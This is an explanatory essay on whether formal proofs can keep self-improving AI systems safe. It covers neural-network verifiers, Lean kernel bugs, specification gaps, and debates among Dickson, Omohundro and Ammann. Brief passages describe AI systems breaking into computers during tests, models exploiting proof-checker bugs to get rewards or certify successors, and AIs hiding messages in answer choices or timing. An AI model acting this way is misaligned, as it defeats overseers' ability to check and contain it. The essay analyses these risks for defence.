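Researchers have compared these tools in a yearly competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which 13 tools faced 3,618 problems about 553 networks. The problems came in 30 sets, up from 25 in 2025, when eight teams took part (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). α,β-CROWN, led by a team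 at the University of Illinois, won in 2026.

The problems vary enormously in size:

| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The drone settles into a steady state from anywhere in a given region |
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable throughout given ranges of five inputs |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | A given image keeps its label if every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
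| Image classifier for 200 kinds of object | 3.6 million | A given image keeps its label under small changes |
| VGG-16, a well-known image classifier | 138 million | A given image keeps its label when anything from one pixel to the whole image changes slightly |

Proofs about larger networks guarantee less. A proof for the drone covers a whole region of possible situations, while one for VGG-16 covers tiny variations on a single photograph, and the competition includes only 18 such problems. Another set of problems requires an invariant over a controller's entire state space, which is the kind of guarantee the tank needs. The networks in that set have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and at most six inputs.

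Even local claims can be too hard to settle. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with methods designed to make robustness provable, and gave the verifier α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 test images. It reached no verdict on 2,994 of them. One network classified 83.5% of its images correctly and was provably robust on 66.0%. A wider version classified 85.4% correctly, but the verifier proved robustness on only 60.3% and ran out of time on another 14.3%, so a gate based on provable robustness would have selected the less accurate network.

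Faster computers will help, but there is no known way to verify every network quickly. One of the competition's problem sets translates logical formulas into networks with a single hidden layer, so that checking a property of the network settles whether any assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast on every network would also solve all such formulas quickly, which no known method can do.

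The transformers in the competition use the same design as language models but have only two or three layers. GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, has more than 1,600 times as many parameters. Another set of problems deals with language. A language model turns a sentence into 30 numbers, and a small classifier uses them to decide, for instance, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The tools try to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in a box that contains the numbers for many paraphrases of the sentence. The proof starts from the 30 numbers, so it does not cover the language model that produced them, and an unusual paraphrase could fall outside the box.

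The proofs also depend on how computers round numbers. Most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but real hardware rounds at every step, and two correct implementations can round differently. Earlier rounds of the competition allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a claim while another refuted it, and both could count as right. In 2026 the organisers checked each counterexample against the exact limits on the input, in one fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that cases very close to the boundary can still change with the details of the calculation.

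Verifiers contain bugs, so the organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong verdict and award 10 for a right one. They also include networks with hidden violations that ordinary searches rarely find. These precautions are sensible because some tools report "proved" without having a proof. For example, SobolBox samples the network's behaviour, and its developer describes its positive verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

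### Proofs from understanding the network

Bounding doesn't require understanding how a network reaches its answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried to use such understanding to make proofs shorter. They studied one-layer transformers trained to pick out the largest of several numbers. Running such a network on every input would prove how accurate it is. That takes about 17 million runs for inputs of 4 numbers with 64 possible values each, but more than $10^{36}$ for inputs of 20 numbers. Researchers who know how the network finds the largest number can cover many inputs with one calculation.

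*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. Researchers write a verifier program that takes the network's weights and an explanation of how they work, and calculates a minimum accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. A better explanation gives a higher guaranteed accuracy with less computation, so the method is useful for grading explanations, whatever its value for safety. Studies from 2024 and 2025 have used it.

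The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation captures the main pattern in the weights but leaves some noise, and a proof has to assume that all the noise pushes in the worst direction. If an explanation has 100 parts and each leaves an error of up to 0.1, the proof must allow for a total error of 10, although errors with random signs would usually add up to about 1. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might in future settle for guarantees about typical cases. Those would help with ordinary inputs, but an attacker looks for inputs on which the errors all go in the same direction.

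Despite progress since then, the LessWrong post *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, written by an advocate of formal methods, calls proofs about the learned component itself "a nonstarter". It notes that even for a toy problem, the computation required for compact proofs grew almost with the cube of the network's width, so doubling the width would multiply the computation by nearly eight. The post favors verifying the infrastructure around the network instead.

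### What is left of a proof after retraining

Suppose retraining the tank's network changes the weight on $h_2$ from $-1$ to $-3$. For $z$ above 2, the output becomes $z-3(z-2)+1=7-2z$, which is negative once $z$ exceeds 3.5. The network still shuts the inlet from 95 to 98.5 litres, but opens it again above that level. The old proof does not reveal this change because it used the old weights.

Moving this weight by less than one third is harmless. Since $h_2$ is at most 3 and $y$ was at least 1, $y$ cannot become negative. Scrivens's method for certifying a neighbourhood of a safe network relies on the same reasoning and is just as conservative here, since the network would stay safe until the weight reached $-2$. For changes beyond the neighbourhood, engineers have to repeat the calculation with the new numbers, but they keep the specification, the verifier and perhaps a list of places where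 splitting helped.

Proofs about code usually survive changes better than proofs about neural networks do, because programs are divided into separate parts. If the code that drives a valve changes but still shuts the valve on command, the proof about the controller that calls it remains valid. An ordinary network isn't divided this way, since training normally adjusts all the weights together and almost any weight can affect any output.

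A network can become harder to verify even if retraining doesn't change its behaviour. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen demonstrated this with problems they contributed to the competition. Their tool, Relusplitter, rewrites a network into one that computes exactly the same function but has more neurons that could be either on or off, so the verifier must consider more cases. A verifier that handled version 10 in a minute may therefore fail on version 11, even if the two behave identically.

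Compact proofs could do somewhat better, because the verifier program accepts any weights. If a retrained network still works the way the explanation describes, running the program again gives a new guarantee without new research. If the network has learned a different method, the program still gives a correct bound, but probably one too low to be useful.

### Programs that arrive with proofs

AI can also write verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write all of the verifier Vibecheck in two months. Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition, ahead of tools that specialists had developed for years. But it has not been proved correct, so users have to rely on its track record.

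Vericoding removes that weakness by having a language model write a program from a formal specification and prove that the program meets it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust with the verifier Verus, and 27% in Lean. Dafny uses an automatic solver for most of the logical steps, whereas a Lean user often has to spell them out. The mix of problems also differs between the languages, so the percentages are not a fair ranking.

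A self-modifying system would change a large existing program, which is harder than writing a short one from scratch. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) therefore uses a second benchmark, Dalek Bench, in which a model must complete or repair Lean proofs inside an existing codebase.

By late 2026, agents were doing more than benchmark exercises. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes agents that wrote verified software without any human review of the code. Verus sends its logical conditions to an automatic solver called z3, and its users previously had to trust z3's answers. The agents built programs that check the proofs a solver outputs, and proved these checkers correct. One is as fast as the fastest unverified checker of its kind. For the Rust packages in the study, Verus users no longer had to trust z3.

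*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* warns that agents can just as easily produce convincing evidence for incorrect software. Its design therefore treats no agent, solver or translation as trusted by default, and it protects the specifications from the agents. People still have to trust the proof checkers' kernels, the compilers, a few parsers and the specifications. The paper identifies the code that guards the specifications as the weaker part, because it is ordinary software.

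Verification also takes less work than it used to. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person directing AI agents built a chain of verified components from an application down to the hardware. Comparable projects had taken expert teams years. The author concludes that verification makes a developer working at the speed of AI agents more productive, because it catches the agents' mistakes before they accumulate. This is a single case, and the author is a specialist in formal methods who does not claim that others would do as well.

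Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make formal verification mainstream, but notes that it was still uncommon in industry, even among engineers who write software for medical devices and aircraft. The verification company Galois, in *High Voltage*, hopes to cut the work from person-years to person-days. Galois and its project partner, the company Math, Inc., still have to show that this works on real critical infrastructure, which relies on millions of lines of old C code.

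Some projects apply formal verification to the software that runs AI. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) introduces Keystone, an ARIA-funded project to build verified software for running language models. Many customers' queries share one processor, so a fault could expose one customer's data to another. A proof could rule out that fault without proving anything about the model's answers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the whole field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and argues that even securing only the parts people can define exactly would leave an AI agent much less to exploit.

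Two events from the summer of 2026, described in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026), show why proofs about code are needed. An OpenAI system produced new mathematical results with proofs that anyone could check, while systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each broke into other organisations' computers during tests. The testers had no comparable proof that their test environments would contain the systems. A test environment is made of code, and people can formally state a requirement such as "no program in here can open a connection to the outside".

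### Proving the wrong statement

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, which may not be what somebody intended. Suppose the specification for the tank's controller is "if the level is above 95, the inlet is shut". A program that never opens the inlet meets this specification, and a model that has to deliver a proof may well produce that program because the proof takes only one line. Adding "if the level is at most 95, the inlet is open" rules out this program.

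A theorem also guarantees nothing about a program if its assumptions contradict each other. If the specification begins "assuming that the level is above 95 and below 90", every program satisfies it, because no level can be both. The checker correctly accepts the proof. Engineers can catch some of these errors by requiring a second proof that the assumptions can all hold at once, or by confirming that the specification rejects a program they know to be bad.

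A specification can also be correct but incomplete. A tester found two bugs involving a compression program that its makers had proved correct in Lean. One let an attacker make the program stop responding, which no specification ruled out. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that runs Lean programs, and the proof had assumed this code was correct. In the discussion of *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, which bumbledraven posted in April 2026, one reader objected to the title because neither bug contradicted the proof.

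### How far to trust the checker

In July 2026 Lean's developers had to repair its kernel twice within a week, although a small checker that many people have inspected should be the most reliable part of the trusted base. The release of 22 July fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug allowed a malicious program to make the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction, and therefore of any theorem. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in simpler ways. Users who checked suspicious proofs with the recommended tool, comparator, were safe.

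The bug fixed on 28 July, which Ramana Kumar discovered, was worse because comparator did not stop it. The *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* traces it to definitions of data types that refer to other types. The kernel builds an auxiliary type when it processes such a definition, and it left out any parameter the definition never used, so that parameter went unchecked. An invalid expression in that position was enough to prove a contradiction. The error was in the program that implements Lean's theory, not in the theory itself. Lean's normal input route would have caught the invalid expression, so an attacker had to send the definition directly to the kernel. A mathematician is unlikely to do this by accident, but a model rewarded for accepted proofs might learn to do it.

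The usual remedy is to run several independent checkers. The Lean project (2026) lists three besides its main C++ kernel (nanoda, lean4lean and nanobruijn) and hosts a public site that compares them. If two checkers have unrelated faults and each wrongly accepts one bad proof in 1,000, both will accept only about one in a million.

That calculation works for accidental errors but fails against an adversary. The checker nanoda did not have the bug of 28 July, but it had another one, and according to Lean's release notes, a single proof can exploit both. Kumar demonstrated this with a false proof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. Both the main kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted the proof. An attacker facing two checkers has to find a bug in each, so the effort roughly doubles instead of multiplying a thousandfold. Extra checkers still help, especially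 if people keep them up to date and the attacker cannot test attacks on them.

Faults outside the kernel can also mislead people. In September 2026, *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, presented a few lines that Lean wrongly marked as a correct proof of the theorem. Claude's version of the real proof is very long. Trail of Bits had found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. It was in a basic function for cutting up text and affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

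These bugs don't make testing a better choice than proof. People found, published and fixed them, and anyone who kept the old proofs can recheck them with the repaired kernel. AI is also good at finding such bugs, which helps defenders if they look first. But late discovery is dangerous in a self-improving system. If a false proof lets in a successor that weakens the gate, that successor may be in control by the time somebody rechecks the proof.

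### Which changes can now come with a proof

Automated proof writing has helped most with changes to ordinary code. An agent that rewrites its own permission checks, test environment or monitoring software can supply a new proof with each edit, so it matters little that the old proof no longer applies. Human experts could never have written proofs fast enough for a system that edits its code every hour. The requirement being proved has to be exact, and the agent must not be able to change it.

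Small controllers can feasibly be checked again after retraining. The competition's collision-avoidance problems consist of 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds each, so the full list takes at most six hours. A system that retrained such a controller once a day could repeat every check before using the new version, and reject any version for which a check failed or ran out of time. For an image classifier, the same procedure would cover only inputs close to the listed images.

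Nothing comparable exists yet for a retrained language model. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* proposes using verified checkers to reward coding agents during training, so that an agent cannot earn the reward by exploiting a faulty solver. This is a promising way to build better coding agents and a form of recursive self-improvement. Even if every program the improved agent wrote came with a proof, there would be no proof about the agent itself.

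A system might also replace its proof checker. Milawa's method allows this if the system first proves that anything the new checker accepts could also be proved with the old one. Repairs like those of July 2026 meet this condition because they only make the checker stricter. But the method assumes that the old checker is sound. If the old checker accepts a proof of a contradiction, it will also accept a proof that any replacement meets the condition, so a system that discovered such a bug before people did could certify any successor.

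## The gap between a proved specification and safety in the world

Even a bug-free proof checker would check only an argument about a description of the world. The proof about the tank assumed that no water enters while the controller keeps the inlet shut. Suppose a plumber connects a second inlet, which the controller cannot operate and which lets in 4 litres per step. The proof is still valid, but its assumption is now false. At 98 litres the controller shuts the first inlet, as the proof requires, and the water still rises to 102 litres.

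The owner can end up with a wet floor and a valid proof in several ways:

| What is wrong | Example | Does the level stay at or below 100? |
|---|---|---|
| The specification | The tank has a crack at the 90-litre mark | Yes, but water runs onto the floor anyway |
| The world model | There is a second inlet, or the sensor reads low | No |
| The rest of the trusted base | One flipped bit in the memory turns the threshold of 95 into 127 | No, because the program that runs is no longer the program in the proof |

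A survey of the pipes would reveal the second inlet, and error-correcting memory would correct the flipped bit. Neither helps with the crack, because the controller already meets its specification. Someone has to notice that the owner wanted a dry floor but the specification doesn't require one.

Cryptographers have found similar faults in systems they called "provably secure". In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption system efficiently could also factor large numbers efficiently. Experts believed that factoring was hard, but nobody had proved it. Ron Rivest then pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking a user into decrypting a chosen message, a possibility the formal requirement had left out. Attackers have also worked out secrets from a computer's power use, which the mathematics does not describe. In one case the proof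 itself was wrong. A team published a signature scheme with a four-page security proof in 2007, and another team broke the scheme two years later.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, collected these cases in MIRI's 2013 *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. MIRI did the research on tiling agents, so this warning came from people who wanted proofs about self-improving AI. Muehlhauser argued that people can never be certain that a specification captures everything they care about, or that a complicated proof has no errors. He summed up the group's view of beneficial AI as "If we prove it correct, it might work", and added that without a proof it definitely would not. His examples support the first claim, but he offers little evidence for the second, which is much bolder.

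The article also quotes a 2005 message in which Yudkowsky explained why proofs appealed to him. If the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because the steps are not independent sources of failure. That is an advantage for a system that changes many times, but it applies only to the reasoning. Each new assumption a proof makes about pumps, sensors or people can be false independently of the others.

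### Where the faults lay in verified software

Software is the easiest place to see how often such faults occur, because people have tested verified programs after the proofs were finished. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months examining IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each of these systems keeps copies of the same data on several computers, which have to stay consistent even when messages go astray, and each came with machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs:

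| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The "shim layer", which connects the verified code to the network and the disk | 11 | Verdi's server expected each request to arrive in one piece, and crashed when it did not |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption at the wrong moment could make IronFleet's tools accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require a repeated request to take effect only once |
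| The verified protocols | 0 | |

Most of the bugs in the shim, the code that connects the verified program to the network and operating system, let in inputs that the proofs did not cover. Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or repeat messages. A repeated message could overwrite newer data with older data, and one lost message could block every later update from the same source. In Verdi, a client could hide a line break and a second command inside the name of a data item. The server then treated the hidden text as a real command and gave wrong answers to later, ordinary requests.

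Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for errors in the protocols, which the proofs covered, and found none, whereas even mature unverified systems have many. The faulty connecting code was typically only a few hundred lines long, and a testing kit aimed at those lines caught 13 of the 16 bugs. The study covered only three research prototypes and did not examine the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifiers, so it is no evidence that those parts were sound.

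*Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) describes the 16 bugs as errors in formal specifications and proofs, but by Fonseca and colleagues' count most were in unproved code. Its fairer criticism is that none of the three verification projects reported finding a mistake in the original protocols, so the proofs mainly confirmed designs that experts had already got right. MIT's lecture notes on the study, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, add that a specification may guarantee too much as well as too little.

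CompCert, a verified compiler for C, has a similar record. By running huge numbers of generated programs through ordinary compilers, testers have found thousands of errors. The few they found in CompCert were in parts that its proof did not cover. The developers of the seL4 kernel publish a list of what their proof assumes. The hardware must behave as described, the start-up code and some low-level code must be correct, and devices that can write directly to memory must be trustworthy. An attack such as Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory, makes the hardware assumption false, so the proof's guarantee no longer holds.

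When a system has been proved to meet its specification, the remaining faults lie where it meets its surroundings, and they are fewer and easier to test for. But a computer network is unusually easy to describe. It can lose, repeat or delay a message, and an engineer can list such possibilities, whereas nobody has a comparable list for a city or a human body.

### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson's basic objection in his 2024 critique of provable safety is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while people want protection from physical events. In his view, guarantees about an AI's effects would at best concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls Dickson's critique one of the two most substantive criticisms of the approach.

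Dickson's main example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to show that the onboard program would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof did not cover the landing itself, and a short circuit could still have stopped the computer. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would have cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

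Dickson adds that a proof that a drone cannot crash would be very valuable, so somebody would already have one if such proofs were practical. This argument was stronger when every proof took experts years. The nearest thing to a counterexample is ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, parts of which researchers have verified. Their proof assumes that the aircraft respond correctly to the system's advice and have no mechanical faults, which supports Dickson's point about symbols.

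He also argues that the worst threats are too complicated to model. He thinks that proving a new DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a virus inside a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes of the life of one specially simplified cell with two billion atoms, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation may be even harder to model, because a chatbot's developer cannot know whether a reader will ignore an answer or put it in a political speech, and a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context.

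Even a perfect model would need accurate data about the initial state of what it models. Google scientists who mapped about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce more than a billion terabytes.

Dickson asks how a buyer could know that a proof applies to the machine in front of them. The wiring may differ from the design, and someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the computer. Ammann answers that cryptographic signatures can tie a proof to a particular system, but acknowledges that people would also need hardware they can trust not to have been tampered with.

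### How far the replies succeed

Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers can prove things about a physical system without simulating it. He gave the example of a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass $m$, position $x$ and speed $v$, and the spring has stiffness $k$, the total energy

$$E=\tfrac12 mv^2+\tfrac12 kx^2$$

stays constant. Since the first term is never negative, $|x|\le\sqrt{2E/k}$ at all times, however long the weight swings. Friction only lowers $E$, so the limit holds for a real spring too. Nor does anyone need exact data about the start, because an upper limit on the initial energy is enough.

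Ammann makes the same point in general terms. A world model must be accurate but need not be exact. "The temperature stays below 50 degrees" can be true and useful even if nobody can predict the temperature. Researchers in formal methods call such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything that can happen and perhaps much that cannot. The tank's "at most 5 litres per step" is an example. This largely answers Dickson's objection about missing data, and it answers the objection about complexity wherever someone can find a true limit tight enough to be useful.

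Ammann proposes a safety test for viruses. A program would pair each protein that the virus encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair could let the virus in. This doesn't require simulating a body, because the interaction takes place in a patch of membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres. If no pair works, the virus cannot infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells, and Ammann accepts this for the sake of caution. She says the wider system she builds on this idea is beyond current capabilities. The specification also misses some dangers. Dickson mentions that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous sequence directly into human cells, and a virus that kills wheat would also pass the test.

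Omohundro would avoid the biology by securing the synthesis machine. An official body would sign each approved sequence, and the machine would erase its cryptographic keys if anyone tampered with it. He told Dickson it was "completely insane" that people could buy such machines without any controls. The official body would still have to judge which sequences are dangerous.

Omohundro's argument from bridges is weaker. Engineers have rules for safe bridges, he wrote, and a program such as Lean could certify that a design follows them. A reader objected that the rules work because bridge designers want their bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could look for a design that met every rule and still fell. Omohundro agreed that today's rules would not withstand a powerful adversary. He also raised the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024 after a ship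 lost power and hit it. Another reader pointed out that a proof about the ship's design would not have ensured that managers paid for the safety features, builders followed the plans, or the crew maintained the ship.

Several commenters thought Dickson had attacked stronger claims than anyone had made. According to Martinez Suñe, the Guaranteed Safe AI approach of Dalrymple and colleagues relies on a known upper bound on the probability of failure, not a failure rate of zero. Another commenter complained that nobody had proposed simulating whole bodies.

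The complaint is fair in the case of Dalrymple and colleagues but less so for the earlier paper. Tegmark and Omohundro described design software that would refuse to produce anything not "provably safe for humans". In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark wanted harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics". Dickson also had a good answer about probabilities. Knowing that a DNA machine makes a pathogen 1% of the time is of little use when a single failure could be a catastrophe and people are trying to cause one.

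A useful limit would therefore have to be very small, and then the world model becomes the weak point. The probability of failure satisfies

$$P(\text{failure}) \;\le\; P(\text{failure if the model is right}) + P(\text{the model is wrong})$$

If a proof reduces the chance of failure within a model of the world to one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the model has missed something, the overall chance of failure can only be guaranteed to be below about 1%. Lowering that bound requires better evidence about the world rather than a better proof.

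### A biology lab and an unpickable lock

Hatfield-Dodds reaches a similar conclusion from experience with testing tools. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* he sees substantial gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the program, and between the program and reality. He says he supports formal verification as one method among several. But he took Tegmark and Omohundro to be asking for proof that DNA is safe for humans, which he thinks would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that they had meant only a list of approved sequences.

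Hatfield-Dodds's deeper objection is that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people and institutions around the machine. In a comment on Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI*, he challenged readers to write a world model and a specification for a biology lab that block unsafe outcomes without also blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist known for work on altering wild species. This is hard because whether an experiment is protective or reckless can depend on the lab that runs it.

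Hatfield-Dodds also staked $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000 that nobody would produce the "provably unpickable mechanical lock" that Goldhaber and Omohundro had suggested as a project. He wins at the end of 2026 unless somebody has verified a design against mechanical picking and made at least three such locks. Otherwise, his opponent wins if experts make credible attempts to pick one by the end of 2027 and fail. The lock is a good test because it is small, its physics is familiar and the attackers are human. The terms already illustrate the problem with specifications. A reader asked what would count as picking, another replied that finding a definition without loopholes was a large part of the task, and the two sides agreed to let other people settle disputes.

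Replying to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates discuss well-understood, closed settings when they argue that the approach is feasible, but dangerous general AI when they argue that it is important. This accurately describes much of the debate. He also wrote that monitoring a system for surprises would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This is less convincing, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks whether the condition holds. In the tank example, a device that measured the level rising with the inlet shut would detect the second inlet within one step.

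### What a more capable successor changes

All of these problems can arise in a system that never changes. Self-improvement widens the gap because engineers check a world model against the behaviour of existing versions, and later versions may behave differently.

Suppose the tank's first controller shuts its valve a few times a day, and a more capable successor learns to keep the level closer to the ideal by opening and shutting the valve every second. The successor has no new tool, and it satisfies the rule about 95 litres. But a valve that shuts suddenly sends a pressure wave through the pipe, and after a week the pipe bursts. The world model included volume but not pressure. That omission was harmless as long as no controller operated the valve in a way that made pressure matter.

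Better planning also makes a system more likely to find such omissions. Suppose the model is wrong about one plan in a million and makes each of those plans look better than it is. A controller that considers only a handful of plans will almost never encounter one. A successor that compares a million plans has about a 63% chance of encountering at least one, and will tend to choose it because it picks the plan with the best predicted result. Even if the successor isn't hostile, its search for the best plan can have the same effect as a deliberate search for flaws in the model.

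A successor may also stop using the concepts in which people wrote the specification. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc explained that an agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world, so the goal may no longer have a clear meaning if the agent replaces that model. The agent then needs a way to translate the goal into its new terms. De Blanc looked for translations that make the old and new models behave as similarly as possible.

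The tank shows how a reasonable translation can fail. Suppose the old controller measured water in litres and its successor measures it in kilograms, which is better physics. A litre of cold water weighs almost exactly a kilogram, so "at most 100 litres" becomes "at most 100 kilograms", and the two rules agree on every case in the old records. Then the owner starts to store hot water. At 90°C, 98 kilograms of water fill about 101.5 litres, so the tank overflows even though the successor's rule is satisfied. An engineer could find this mistake in a minute, but if the specification contains words such as "person" or "harm", there may be no agreement on the right translation.

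*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the arguments that guests made on a popular podcast. It summarizes Yampolskiy as arguing that a self-modifying system can always store parts of its code in its environment, so guarantees about its properties become impossible to maintain. For example, the tank's controller might write a note into a maintenance log, and a later version might read the note and follow it. An inspector who examined either program alone would miss the instruction in the log.

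"Always" is too strong, because a proof can treat whatever a program reads as arbitrary and show that no text in the log, whoever wrote it, can make the controller open the inlet above 95. It then makes no difference where the instruction was stored. The hidden command in Verdi shows what happens when developers forget to do this, but it is an ordinary fault that they can fix. Yampolskiy's argument is much stronger for a system that can run code elsewhere. If the controller rents a server and the program there opens a valve in another building, a proof about the original controller does not cover what happens. If an agent has a web browser and a bank account, a proof about the agent may cover only a small part of what it causes.

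### Narrow and conservative specifications

Ammann responds to most of these problems by proposing narrower specifications. A specification can mark out states that a system must never enter, with a wide margin around them, without having to define safety in general.

One design she describes doesn't require a proof that the main controller is safe. Suppose the tank's valve takes a full step to close, so up to 5 litres still flow in after the command to shut. A backup controller that only ever shuts the valve can keep the level from exceeding 100 litres if it takes over at 95 or below. The main controller, which may be a neural network that rewrites itself daily, can therefore take any action while the level is at or below 90, because one more step raises it to 95 at most. Above 90 the backup takes over, and the level ends at 100 at most. The check covers the next two steps and doesn't involve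 examining the main controller's code, so it remains valid for every successor that cannot bypass it. The design also avoids the translation problem, provided that the device measures the actual water level instead of relying on the successor's report.

Ammann suggests a similar limit on what an AI can communicate. If 1,024 designs all meet a specification, an AI that chooses among them can hide a 10-bit message in its choice, since $2^{10}=1{,}024$. If it must also prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This limit doesn't depend on how clever the AI is. But a reader pointed out that the AI might convey more through how long it takes to answer, so engineers would have to control the timing too. Another reader asked what share of economically valuable work could meet such a requirement. That share would be small,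 because most requests, such as for a business plan or a bridge, have many acceptable answers.

These examples protect something definite, such as a tank or the person who reads the answer. To prove that a tank is safe from an AI, engineers need a model of the tank and of every way to reach it, but proving that an AI will harm nothing anywhere would require a model of everything. A programmer discussing Dickson's critique gave the example of a program that sends ordinary requests to a database on the internet and triggers an unknown bug in it. Engineers can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but to prove that it never triggers such a bug, they would need a description of all the other software it might ever contact.

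Narrow specifications therefore hold up best as AI systems improve themselves if people attach them to the things they want to protect. Ammann expects that many narrow applications could add up to broad protection. She does not propose the approach for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what individual people do. The approach would also leave gaps between the protected things. When a reader suggested that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure underground, out of reach of everyone's safeguards, Omohundro called the problem "potentially huge" and said he did not yet understand it well.

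Ammann also sets an upper limit on how capable an AI the approach can handle. The AI must be unable to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone, because a successor that could do so might defeat any world model based on known ones. Recursive self-improvement could take a system past that limit between one approval and the next. The proof that a gate checks depends on the successor being below the limit, so before relying on the proof, someone has to assess each successor's capabilities, which can only be done with tests.

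## How safety engineering treats systems that change after approval

Many dangerous machines change after engineers approve them. Airlines install new flight software, and hospitals receive retrained versions of diagnostic programs. Ordinary safety engineering handles these changes by relying on four assumptions: engineers know the design, they can list the hazards in advance, their evidence applies to one particular version, and somebody reviews the system again when it changes.

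For the tank, an engineer would list what could go wrong, such as an overflow or a burst pipe, and show what prevents each. The engineer would also record the exact controller program, pump and valve that the evidence covers. Anyone who later fitted a stronger pump would have to check which entries on the list it affects.

### Certifying aircraft software

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) how manufacturers can get software approved under the industry standard DO-178C. Engineers first assess how serious it would be if a function of the aircraft failed. That severity sets the software's level, with level A the most demanding. The manufacturer must then supply evidence that it has met every objective listed for that level.

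Test flights alone could not provide this evidence. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that commercial aviation counts a failure as "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion flight hours. To show that rate with 95% confidence, testers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night about 340 years. After a software change, someone would also have to decide whether the earlier hours still counted.

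In *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), the FAA also recommends that manufacturers list every foreseeable source of software error, such as division by zero or corrupted memory, with a remedy for each. For levels A and B, it further recommends protection while the software runs, because analysing the code in advance may not be enough.

Before modifying approved software, a manufacturer carries out a change impact analysis to identify the starting version, what will change, and what it has to verify again. The analysis covers the development tools, the processor, the configuration data and the interfaces as well as the code. It must also cover unmodified parts that the change affects, so a competent analysis would identify the tank's stronger pump.

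The procedure is thorough but slow. If each analysis took a week, a controller that proposed one edit an hour would have made 168 proposals before the engineers finished the first. The FAA also wants safeguards against accidentally enabling software loading during flight. Users may modify parts of some airborne software, but the manufacturer must develop those parts to at least the level assigned to them. Change is therefore allowed as long as people have decided beforehand where it may happen and how much evidence it needs.

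### The call for a new science

In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Yampolskiy and Fox argued that AI needs its own safety engineering. They challenged scientists to build systems with "human-friendly values that they provably retain, even under recursive self-improvement". Their "grand challenge" is to develop a safety mechanism that still works after thousands of generations without human involvement. Ideally, each version would prove that it and its next upgrade were safe, and outsiders could examine the proof.

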